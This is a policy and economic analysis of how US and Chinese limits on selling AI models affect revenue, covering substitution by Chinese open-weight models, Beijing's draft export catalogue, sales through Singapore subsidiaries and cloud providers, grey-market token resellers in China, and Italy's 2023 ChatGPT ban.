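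Nobody has properly measured the total loss. The technology boom of the late 1990s would have hidden a loss of a few hundred million dollars a year, just as Anthropic's growth hides its losses now, but it is much less likely to have hidden $60 billion. American dominance through 1999 suggests the forecasts were much too high. They were never properly tested, though, because they assumed the rules would stay the same, and the government loosened them in 1996 and again in 1998, partly because of the lobbying that the forecasts supported.

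### Forecasts of lost chip sales

In *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020), Boston Consulting Group forecast that American chipmakers would lose 16 percent of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share over three to five years if Washington kept the restrictions then in force. They would lose 37 percent of revenue and 18 points of share if it banned all sales to Chinese customers. The firm expected them to cut research spending severely as a result, because they pay for research out of sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, commissioned the study.

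Washington then went well beyond the restrictions in force in early 2020, but did not impose a complete ban. The consultants' reasoning implied that the American share of world chip sales would fall from about 48 percent to 40 percent or lower, but it was about 50 percent in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

The forecast's main omission was demand for AI chips, which no one could reasonably have expected it to predict. The American share might have been even higher without the controls. But the forecast also warned of a spiral in which lower sales lead to less research, weaker products and still lower sales. That has not happened to Nvidia, the most exposed company. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57 percent in the year to October 2026.

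ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019) looked beyond chips to a range of emerging technologies that Congress had told the Commerce Department to consider controlling. ITIF, a Washington research group partly funded by technology companies, forecast that American firms would lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion of exports over five years, depending on how strict the controls were. The department mostly added narrow controls on particular items instead of the broad ones ITIF had warned about.

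The reasoning in forecasts like these is more useful than the totals. Their sponsors wanted looser rules, which is a reason to check the assumptions, but the larger problem is that the forecasters had to guess how governments would act and how fast the rest of the market would grow. Five-year estimates of what limits on AI models will cost require the same two guesses, which are probably harder to make for AI.

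### What carries over to AI models

AI developers, like chipmakers and software firms, have high fixed costs. A company pays to train a model, design a chip or write a program before it sells anything, and that cost is the same however many customers it is allowed to serve. A lost sale therefore reduces its profit more than it would for a seller of ordinary goods. Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 in revenue after paying to produce what it sells. Software firms in the 1990s would have kept close to $100. AI developers probably keep less than either, because every answer uses expensive computing, but what they keep still has to pay for training the next model.

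Foreign substitutes matter for AI models too, and in earlier cases some already existed when American controls took effect. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers in allied countries earned 14 to 17 percent more revenue after their Chinese customers came under the controls. The listed Chinese firms also formed about 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and ended up with roughly as many suppliers as before.

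Other substitutes appear because the limit gives firms a reason to develop them. Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of goods with possible military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. But these firms also raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent.

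The two studies differ on whether foreign sellers stepped in, which may be partly due to how officials chose the 2007 list. Officials dropped some products because China could buy them from other countries, so the goods that stayed on the list were probably harder to replace. A limit on AI models would be more like a limit on easily replaced goods wherever Chinese open-weight models are good enough, and more like a limit on hard-to-replace goods for the most difficult work. Patents are also a weak sign of commercial success, and research can take years to produce something that wins customers from an American firm.

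AI models are delivered very differently from chips or satellites. An AI company holds no stock made for one country, so it would not face anything like Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for unwanted chips. It can use the same computers to serve other customers the same day. Sales can also resume quickly, as Fable 5's did after the June order, whereas a satellite maker may wait two or three years between winning a contract and delivering the satellite.

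AI models also go out of date much faster than communications satellites, which typically work for about 15 years. An operator that bought a French satellite in 2003 might not have needed another until 2018, while a company that chooses a Chinese model this month may reconsider when the next American model comes out. This makes it easier for an AI developer to win back customers after a limit ends, though even a short limit can last for much of the time a model is in the lead, as in June 2026. The three years that Crosignani and colleagues allowed for finding new customers would span many generations of models.

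Scarce capacity is probably the most important difference between Anthropic and the average supplier in the New York Fed study. If those suppliers had had buyers waiting, they should have been able to replace the customers they lost. Nvidia did have buyers waiting for its best chips, and its revenue kept growing. Anthropic has looked more like Nvidia, despite its price cuts in 2026. Applying the study's 8 percent loss to Anthropic would mean about $3 billion in lost revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than most of the earlier estimates. That figure would be too high for a company that has to ration its computing capacity, though reasonable if it had capacity to spare.

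## Who serves the customers that are turned away

Chinese developers won customers when American companies stopped serving China, but most of their growth in other countries has probably come from people who were free to buy an American model. They have also earned little from that growth so far. Zhipu and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, together took in about $180 million in 2025, less than Anthropic's executive expected the ownership rule to cost. Since October 2026 the Chinese government has been preparing its own export limits, which could leave customers that American companies refuse with fewer substitutes.

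### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their API traffic on July 9. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but OpenAI had enforced the list loosely, and many Chinese start-ups had built products on its models.

Chinese providers made offers to these developers almost at once. Zhipu promised 150 million free tokens and help moving software to its models, Tencent offered 100 million tokens and Baidu 50 million. The companies were already in a price war. In May DeepSeek had released a model at a very low price, Alibaba then cut the price of one model by 97 percent, and Baidu made two smaller models free. Because prices were so low, the Chinese companies probably gained much less revenue from the developers who left OpenAI that summer than OpenAI lost.

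Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, which ran them in data centres outside the country. A large company with an Azure contract could carry on much as before, and OpenAI still received its share of the sale. OpenAI's withdrawal mainly affected small developers without one.

China's own rules had already closed the consumer market. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow content rules, and most must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. No American chatbot had done so, and the authorities blocked ChatGPT. But the rules exempt companies that use a model internally or build products only for customers abroad. The sales OpenAI gave up in July 2024 were to this exempt group, for example a Shenzhen exporter that used GPT-4 to write product listings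 for American shoppers. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* suggests that multinationals could limit their obligations in China by selling AI to businesses instead of the public, and could find local partners to help with filings.

Zhipu's sales show no clear break after OpenAI's withdrawal. Its revenue grew by 117 percent in 2023, the year before OpenAI left, by 151 percent in 2024 and by 132 percent in 2025. Half-year revenue rose from 45 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to about 268 million in the second, then fell to 191 million in the first half of 2025. Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models for large organisations, which often complete such projects late in the year, so this seasonal pattern probably explains more of the jump than OpenAI's withdrawal does. Alibaba's sales of AI-related cloud products had also been more than doubling year on year since the third quarter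 of 2023.

The withdrawal may still have had effects that don't show up in revenue. Chinese developers who switched gave local providers feedback and a reason to copy the format of OpenAI's API, and the shared format later made it easier for foreign customers to switch too. Nobody has measured this effect, and Chinese providers had good reasons to copy the format anyway.

### Chinese models outside China

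Estimates of Chinese models' share of use outside China range from about 1 percent to more than half, depending on which users they count. The highest come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic and reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models' weekly share rose from barely 1 percent in late 2024 to almost 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 percent over the year. According to the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in the week of February 9, 2026, with 4.12 trillion tokens to 2.94 trillion.

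That is 58 percent of the two countries' combined tokens, but a much smaller share of the spending. If the average Chinese token sold for a seventh of the American price, Chinese models would have received about 17 percent of the spending. That price ratio is an assumption, though Zhipu has advertised a discount of that size.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are individual programmers and small firms who use the marketplace because they like to switch between models. The data exclude banks that buy Claude from Amazon and companies that run Qwen on their own machines. Some of the customers are in China. The 2025 study attributed about 6 percent of use to accounts billed in China and 9 percent to accounts billed in Singapore, where many Chinese groups have subsidiaries.

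Downloads are a better guide to interest in open-weight models. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American ones. Hugging Face's review in spring 2026 put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41 percent. Growth alone can't explain so large a jump, so the two counts probably differ in method. Neither count shows how much a model is used. An automated system may download the same file every night, and a student who tries a model once counts the same as a company that downloads it once and serves a million people with it.

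Surveys of large companies give the lowest figures for Chinese models' share of use. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 percent of American companies' use of models through APIs. It surveyed buyers in the United States, where caution about Chinese technology is strongest. A survey can also miss Chinese models inside other companies' products. A firm whose programmers use Cursor's Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi, may not think it uses a Chinese model.

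Some well-known companies openly use Chinese models. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American home-rental company Airbnb, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. Airbnb could have bought any American model, so sales limits don't explain its choice.

Governments have both funded work on Chinese models and banned Chinese AI products. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built the 2025 version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Qwen, a Chinese model, after using Meta's Llama for an earlier version. Australia and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, largely because of concerns about data reaching China. An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own computers avoids much of that problem, so a government may ban a Chinese app and still fund work on a Chinese model.

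### What Chinese developers earn abroad

Published revenue is less impressive than token counts. MiniMax, the best available example of a Chinese developer earning money abroad, reported $79 million for 2025, up 159 percent, with more than 70 percent from outside mainland China. But about two-thirds of its revenue came from its own consumer apps, such as Talkie, where people chat with fictional characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. Very little of that app revenue is business that Anthropic turned away. Sales to developers and companies, which are closer to what Anthropic sells, came to roughly $26 million.

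Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, reported revenue of 724 million yuan for 2025, or about $100 million. Most of its business was in China, and in the first half of the year about 85 percent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. The two companies' combined revenue was about 4 percent of Anthropic's in 2025.

MiniMax and Zhipu's sales grew quickly in early 2026. MiniMax said its annualised revenue had passed $150 million in February. Zhipu reported in March that its API business had reached an annualised 1.7 billion yuan (about $240 million), roughly 60 times the level a year earlier. Together, these come to around $390 million, or 2 percent of Anthropic's annualised first-quarter revenue. The total excludes Zhipu's installation business and other large Chinese providers, including Alibaba, whose model sales are part of its cloud business, and DeepSeek,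 which is privately held.

Zhipu's API growth is the strongest evidence that refused customers can help a rival. The day after Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, Zhipu offered Claude's users 20 million free tokens and advertised a coding subscription with three times Claude's usage at a seventh of the price. Its API business grew rapidly over the following months. But Zhipu had launched the subscription a few days before Anthropic's announcement, and it also released much better coding models during those months. Its published figures do not show how many of the new customers had lost access to Claude.

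The discount limits what a Chinese developer can earn from such customers. If all the customers Anthropic refused, who spent $200–300 million, had moved to Zhipu and paid a seventh as much for the same work, Zhipu would have received $29–43 million. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but it would have raised Zhipu's by 29 to 43 percent. The same amount would matter less to Alibaba or ByteDance, which can pay for AI research with income from shopping and advertising.

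Many refused customers would not go to a Chinese supplier. Lo mentions that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude in April and June 2026 because of a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. A New York bank is unlikely to send its clients' documents to a model hosted in China. Its Hong Kong staff probably use another model the bank has approved, or none. American competitors can also serve some of the Chinese-owned businesses that Anthropic refuses.

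### Limits, price, licences and quality

If sales limits caused most of the growth of Chinese models, those models should have gained most where American ones are unavailable, and there is some evidence that they did. A Microsoft report from January 2026 estimated DeepSeek's share of chatbot use at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. OpenAI does not support any of these countries, though Beijing's own blocking explains much of the Chinese figure. DeepSeek's share was far lower in North America and most of Europe, where customers can choose freely.

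But the places where limits had the clearest effect are a small part of the market. Belarus and Cuba would not bring an American company much revenue even if it could sell there. DeepSeek was also two to four times as popular in Africa as in most other regions, and American companies serve most African countries. Microsoft attributed DeepSeek's popularity there partly to its free chatbot and partly to promotion through companies such as Huawei. Microsoft sells competing products, but it had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

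Price is probably the most common reason to choose a Chinese model over an American one when both are available. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's as cheaper, customisable and possible to run on the customer's own computers. A company that sorts a million support emails a month may not need the best model, and it has a strong reason to test a weaker one at a seventh of the price.

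However, the OpenRouter study found only a weak link between price and use. Across models, a 10 percent lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This comparison understates the importance of price, because more expensive models also tend to be better, which attracts customers. Still, Zhipu's experience suggests that customers care about more than price. When it released GLM-5 in February 2026, it raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 percent, citing strong demand.

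Zhipu could charge more partly because its models were improving. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that its later GLM-5.2 was rapidly closing the gap with frontier models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* said much the same of Kimi K3 in July. Better Chinese models win customers whether or not American companies limit sales. They also make each limit more expensive for the seller, because a refused customer gives up less by switching.

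Open licences matter most to customers who cannot use an American API. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company needs a model it can run itself. Anthropic does not sell one, so a Chinese model in that hospital does not replace a sale of Claude. Meta used to supply many such customers, but Llama 4 disappointed developers in 2025 and the best Chinese models overtook it. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, but Chinese laboratories have published large new ones more often.

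The Chinese government has also encouraged the open release of models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source ecosystem as part of its "AI+" plan, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The plan may have led some laboratories to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed, though DeepSeek was publishing its weights well before then. A laboratory with little reputation abroad also has a commercial reason to give its weights away, because foreign customers can test the model without having to trust the company.

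American limits therefore seem to explain much of the use of Chinese models in a few closed markets and only a small part of it elsewhere. However, data on tokens and downloads do not show whether a customer chose Qwen because it was cheap or because they feared losing access to an American model, and nobody published a count of the customers who switched because of the June 2026 order.

### China's Announcement No. 48

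On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes restrictions on exporting AI technology. It would revise a catalogue that has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains. Exporters need a licence for anything on the restricted list, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They can export technologies on neither list without a licence but must register the contract.

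China's draft export controls add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of tools that use AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that the 23 AI items include training methods for large models, agent systems and computing clusters, and that the controls extend to models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology.

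The threshold for a particular model is therefore what it contains and where it goes. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who said the deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The spokesperson applied this test to the main ways of selling a model:

| How the customer abroad gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
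|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not an export |
| Lightweight version on a local device | Not an export |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Export licence needed |

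The American order in June treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over the internet as an export. Beijing would do almost the reverse, controlling the transfer of restricted models but not their use online. A Chinese company could sell a factory in Poland API access to a restricted model without a licence, but would need one to install the model on the factory's servers.

It is less clear how many models would count as restricted. The spokesperson said the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export. But general-purpose models are getting better at finding software vulnerabilities without special training, and Anthropic found in tests in June that even Kimi K2.7 could write the exploit at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. Depending on how broadly the item on vulnerability discovery is read, it might cover only specialised security tools or most of the strongest Chinese models.

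One part of the announcement already applies and requires companies to register certain exports in advance while the final catalogue is pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. 财联社 learned that MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad.

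The public comment period closed on November 15. The restrictions take effect only when the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, and the ministries can still change the draft. Companies have to keep registering the affected exports in the meantime.

Chinese officials and companies presented the registrations as good news for foreign customers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes Yuyuan Tantian as writing that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual." The founder of a Chinese start-up that sells to businesses abroad told the Chinese newswire 财联社 that unclear rules had made companies cautious about foreign business. A stock analyst told the newswire that some foreign customers had been waiting to see how the legal risk developed. If they are right, a clear procedure could increase Chinese sales abroad,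 but both spoke anonymously and had reason to welcome the policy.

### Fewer substitutes

A bigger worry for foreign users is that the licences may stop being automatic. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off open models, though it is not doing so now. Under the draft, officials could slow a release without a new law, by taking longer over the licence or asking for changes to the model first.

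Webster thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open-source development and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese companies would prefer openness, and some warned regulators about tighter controls when officials consulted them that month, according to TechRepublic. They have built their foreign business on models that anyone can download, and a company that had to keep its best model closed would lose much of its appeal to customers who want to run the model themselves.

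Existing open-weight models would remain available because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Foreign users could keep using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights became public in the same month as the draft, but these models would fall behind as better ones came out.

Customers who wanted a newer Chinese model would then have to use it over the internet, which the draft allows, but they would lose one of the main reasons for choosing a Chinese model. A German company that left Claude because the US government could cut off its access would gain little security from an API that the Chinese provider or the Chinese government could cut off. The company would also have to send the provider its data.

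Chinese companies may not have the computing power to serve all these customers. According to Rhodium Group, an American rule issued in November 2026 stopped Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. For 2027, it estimates the computing power installed in the United States at 6 times the total available to Chinese firms, or 12 times if Washington strictly enforces its controls. Chinese developers can avoid this limit by publishing their models, which foreign hosts then run on their own machines. If Beijing restricted publication while Washington restricted computing power, Chinese developers would have trouble expanding either way.

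Chinese restrictions on model weights would least affect the customers whom Anthropic's ownership rule excludes. The ministry promises automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, so a Chinese group could probably still supply a restricted model to its subsidiary in Singapore. Independent foreign companies would find it harder to get the best Chinese weights. Most of them can still buy from American providers, and with fewer alternatives they would be less likely to leave over fears of another order. Chinese restrictions could therefore reduce the cost of American sales limits, mainly by helping American companies keep customers they never meant to refuse.

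## Sales through foreign subsidiaries, resellers and cloud licences

Some customers covered by a sales limit never switch models because they can still get the one they want through a foreign subsidiary, cloud company or reseller. OpenAI and Google lawfully sell to Chinese groups' subsidiaries in Singapore and keep the revenue. Unauthorised resellers in China offer Claude for as little as a tenth of its official price, and Anthropic receives only part of what that use would normally cost, or nothing. Nobody has published a reliable total for any of these channels, but the low prices suggest that providers earn much less from use that bypasses the limits than the amount of use would imply.

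### Subsidiaries in Singapore

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in an American court as "arbitrary and capricious", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

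The sales were lawful. The 1260H list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy, and does not stop private American companies from selling to the firms on it. Export controls do restrict private sellers, but they apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* explains that a subsidiary incorporated there operates under Singaporean law and can sign contracts that its mainland parent cannot. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is also unsettled. Washington was restricting a few of the newest models that month, including GPT-5.6, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* notes that there was no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies.

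OpenAI defended its policy of blocking direct access from mainland China while serving certain Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". It meant the nationality of a company's owners, so it was rejecting an ownership test like Anthropic's. Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and that geographical limits alone do not stop sophisticated users.

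Anthropic would refuse all three subsidiaries, whatever they wanted to use Claude for. Many of the businesses that Chinese groups run from Singapore are probably ordinary ones. Fortune (2026) describes the city as often the first step abroad for companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. For example, Lazada, an online shopping company based in Singapore and owned by Alibaba, launched a shopping assistant in 2023 that ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Under Anthropic's rule, Lazada could not have built the assistant on Claude, even though it serves shoppers in Southeast Asia.

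But the same subsidiary can employ people who work on the parent's own models. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it suspected of distillation, and reported them to the US government. OpenAI can cite this as evidence that its monitoring works, though critics can reply that it acted only after the users had gained access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, thinks companies based in China should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they connect from. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) calls Singapore a "side door".

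Neither OpenAI nor Google said how much the three groups spend. The nearest public figure is from Anthropic, which estimated that it lost the low hundreds of millions of dollars by refusing customers of this kind. OpenAI and Google could have received some of that money. Because the sales were made openly and without a discount for risk, they would have earned as much from them as from sales to any other business customer.

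### What a cloud company checks

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company signs the contract, sends the bill and manages the account. Anthropic decides who can use the model, but it may never deal with the customer. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from these sales.

In the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic made the decision and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, carried it out. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions (Reuters, *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). That was simple because the instruction covered everyone. An ownership rule is harder to pass on because it applies only to some customers.

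The cloud company and Anthropic each have part of the information they would need. The cloud company knows the customer's legal name, billing country and payment method, and may have years of other dealings with the customer. Anthropic can see patterns across many accounts, such as hundreds sending similar requests, and knows which companies it has already banned. Neither company's records necessarily show who ultimately owns the customer.

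In June 2026 AWS changed its terms to let it share metadata attached to Claude requests with Anthropic, so that Anthropic can attribute the use. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says this formalises a new data-sharing relationship. The metadata should help Anthropic connect suspicious activity on AWS with accounts it has seen elsewhere, though the stated purpose is attribution, not enforcement.

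The law does little to settle who must check buyers. Anthropic set its ownership rule itself, so a cloud company's duty to apply it comes from its contract with Anthropic. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but the proposal covered rented computing power, not access to a finished model. Where an export control applies, a company cannot protect itself by avoiding information about its buyers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to follow up on warning signs.

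Cloud companies also have less reason than Anthropic to investigate a doubtful case, though this doesn't mean they ignore the rule. A cloud company keeps a share of each sale of Claude, and a customer who buys Claude often buys storage and computing as well. The cloud company loses all of this revenue if it turns the customer away, while Anthropic, which set the rule, gets whatever protection it provides.

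Microsoft sells both OpenAI's models and Claude on its Azure cloud. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary may have an Azure account and use GPT models on it, but must not use Claude on the same account. Microsoft therefore can't rely on one check when the customer signs up, and has to apply different rules to different products.

### Ant Group and ByteDance

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were using Claude despite the ownership rule. They included Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that Ant had access to Claude Code through workarounds, and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers who used personal Claude subscriptions. Other companies bought access on Azure through foreign subsidiaries. Chang's *Anthropic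 tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) also mentions overseas entities and cloud services. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and none of these accounts gives the number of people involved or the amount they spent.

Anthropic would have earned quite different amounts through these routes. A foreign subsidiary that buys metered access on Azure pays the normal price for every token, but an engineer with a personal plan pays at most $200 a month, however much the employer would have spent under a business contract. If 1,000 engineers had held the most expensive plan for a year, Anthropic would have received $2.4 million. That is slightly more than it earns from an average large customer, and ByteDance could easily have become a far larger customer than that.

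Anthropic responded that it bans accounts that break its rules, works with its partners to find them, and keeps updating its detection systems. It described itself as "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies". It had already required some users to verify their identity and blocked payments from Chinese banks. It now said it was also targeting "transfer stations", the Chinese term for services that resell access.

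The contrast with OpenAI suggests that strict rules can make it harder to see who is using a model, an effect the revenue figures leave out. A Chinese group that buys openly in Singapore has a contract, a known address and a reason not to lose its account. If the provider bans the group and the group's engineers carry on through personal subscriptions, the provider earns less and knows less about its users. Anthropic can answer that some groups will stop using the model, and that an open account would give the rest far more access than they can get in secret. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this.

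### Unauthorised resellers

On October 2, 2026, The Information published *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an investigation of the Chinese trade in access to American models. It quotes an occupant of an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, who said that six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models.

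Estimates of the number of resellers in China are very rough. 안 (2026), in the ZDNet Korea column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, gives a range from thousands to tens of thousands. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives only the upper figure. The number of sellers is also a poor measure of use. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who studied the market in May 2026, found that most participants handle only one or two steps between the account and the final customer. Several sellers may therefore be offering shares of the same accounts.

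The buyers include academics and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. By 안's account, Anthropic accused the AI developer MiniMax of running a resale service through a separate company that did not disclose the relationship. The service reportedly sold Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's own. 안 is MiniMax's business partner for the Korean market and discloses this in the column.

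Qian found prices as low as a tenth of the official rate, with a dollar's worth of Claude tokens often selling for around one yuan, or 14 cents. Zhipu advertised about the same discount on its coding subscription when Anthropic introduced the ownership rule. At such prices a Chinese programmer can choose between Claude and a Chinese model mostly on quality, so the resale market probably takes some business from Chinese model makers too. This weakens the argument that customers Anthropic refuses will strengthen its Chinese rivals, at least for customers who are willing to break the rules.

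The resellers can charge so little because many don't pay the official price. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* lists free credits for new accounts, subscriptions shared among dozens of users and accounts paid for with stolen cards. Willison (2026) adds chargebacks, in which a card company takes back a payment from the provider.

Shared subscriptions alone could account for the lowest prices. Suppose a $200-a-month plan allows use that would cost $2,000 at metered rates. A reseller who sold all of it at a tenth of the official price would take in $200 and break even. Anthropic would also collect $200, but it set that price for one person's intermittent use, and dozens of customers sharing an account can keep it busy all the time. If serving that much use costs Anthropic $800, it loses $600 a month on the account. These figures are invented, but any fixed-price subscription with generous limits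 carries this risk.

Some of the cheap access is also not what the seller claims. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited 17 resale services and found that many had substituted other models. One service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with nearly 84 percent for Google's official version, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer who orders Claude Opus may get a cheaper Claude model or Alibaba's Qwen. If the reseller supplies Qwen, the only harm to Anthropic is to its reputation, so the sale should not be counted as leakage.

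Resellers may also make money by selling the conversations that pass through their servers, which other companies can use for distillation. In May, Qian had found no evidence of organised sales of such records. According to 안, Anthropic said in September that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought some from a data supplier. A reseller that can sell these records may be willing to sell tokens at a loss.

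Other resellers appear to pay Anthropic properly. IANS, citing a South Korean newspaper's account of the investigation, reports that some have set up companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which then sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. A reseller with such a contract can't sell at a tenth of the official price for long unless it has another source of income. These resellers presumably charge much more and sell to businesses that want a reliable service and the real model.

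### How much passes through the resellers

Anthropic's investigations give a few examples of how much Claude is used through resellers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run fake profiles on dating apps, which sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026.

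Large numbers of messages can still bring in little money. If each of the studio's messages had cost one cent at official prices, the two weeks would have come to about $24,000, or some $600,000 over a year. In June, Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. At ten cents each, a generous price for short exchanges though not for long programming sessions, those would have been worth $2.9 million. Sums of this size barely affect Anthropic's revenue, though the exchanges may matter a great deal to a rival laboratory.

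Bans cut off some resellers' customers only temporarily. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to American models, and had partners take down the networks behind it. The operator returned within days. Qian describes a market in which a reseller who loses one supplier of accounts can buy from another, which helps explain the quick return.

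Governments might do more to reduce the trade than the companies can. Feldman argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue resellers. The Chinese government has its own reasons to act. It had largely tolerated domestic AI companies' use of American models, but in September 2026 its internet regulator began investigating companies that Anthropic had named, later focusing on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had said that these two passed their own customers' requests to Claude, including material from Chinese police and apparently the military. 안 infers that the regulator was worried about sensitive data reaching American servers. Small resellers raise the same concern, because every request they forward leaves the country.

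### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best evidence on how fast people get round a location limit comes from Italy. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on April 28 after making changes.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, studied the first days of Italy's block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the work of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days, then recovered. They also compared Italy's daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, with a weighted combination of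 other countries that had followed the same pattern before the block. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose significantly.

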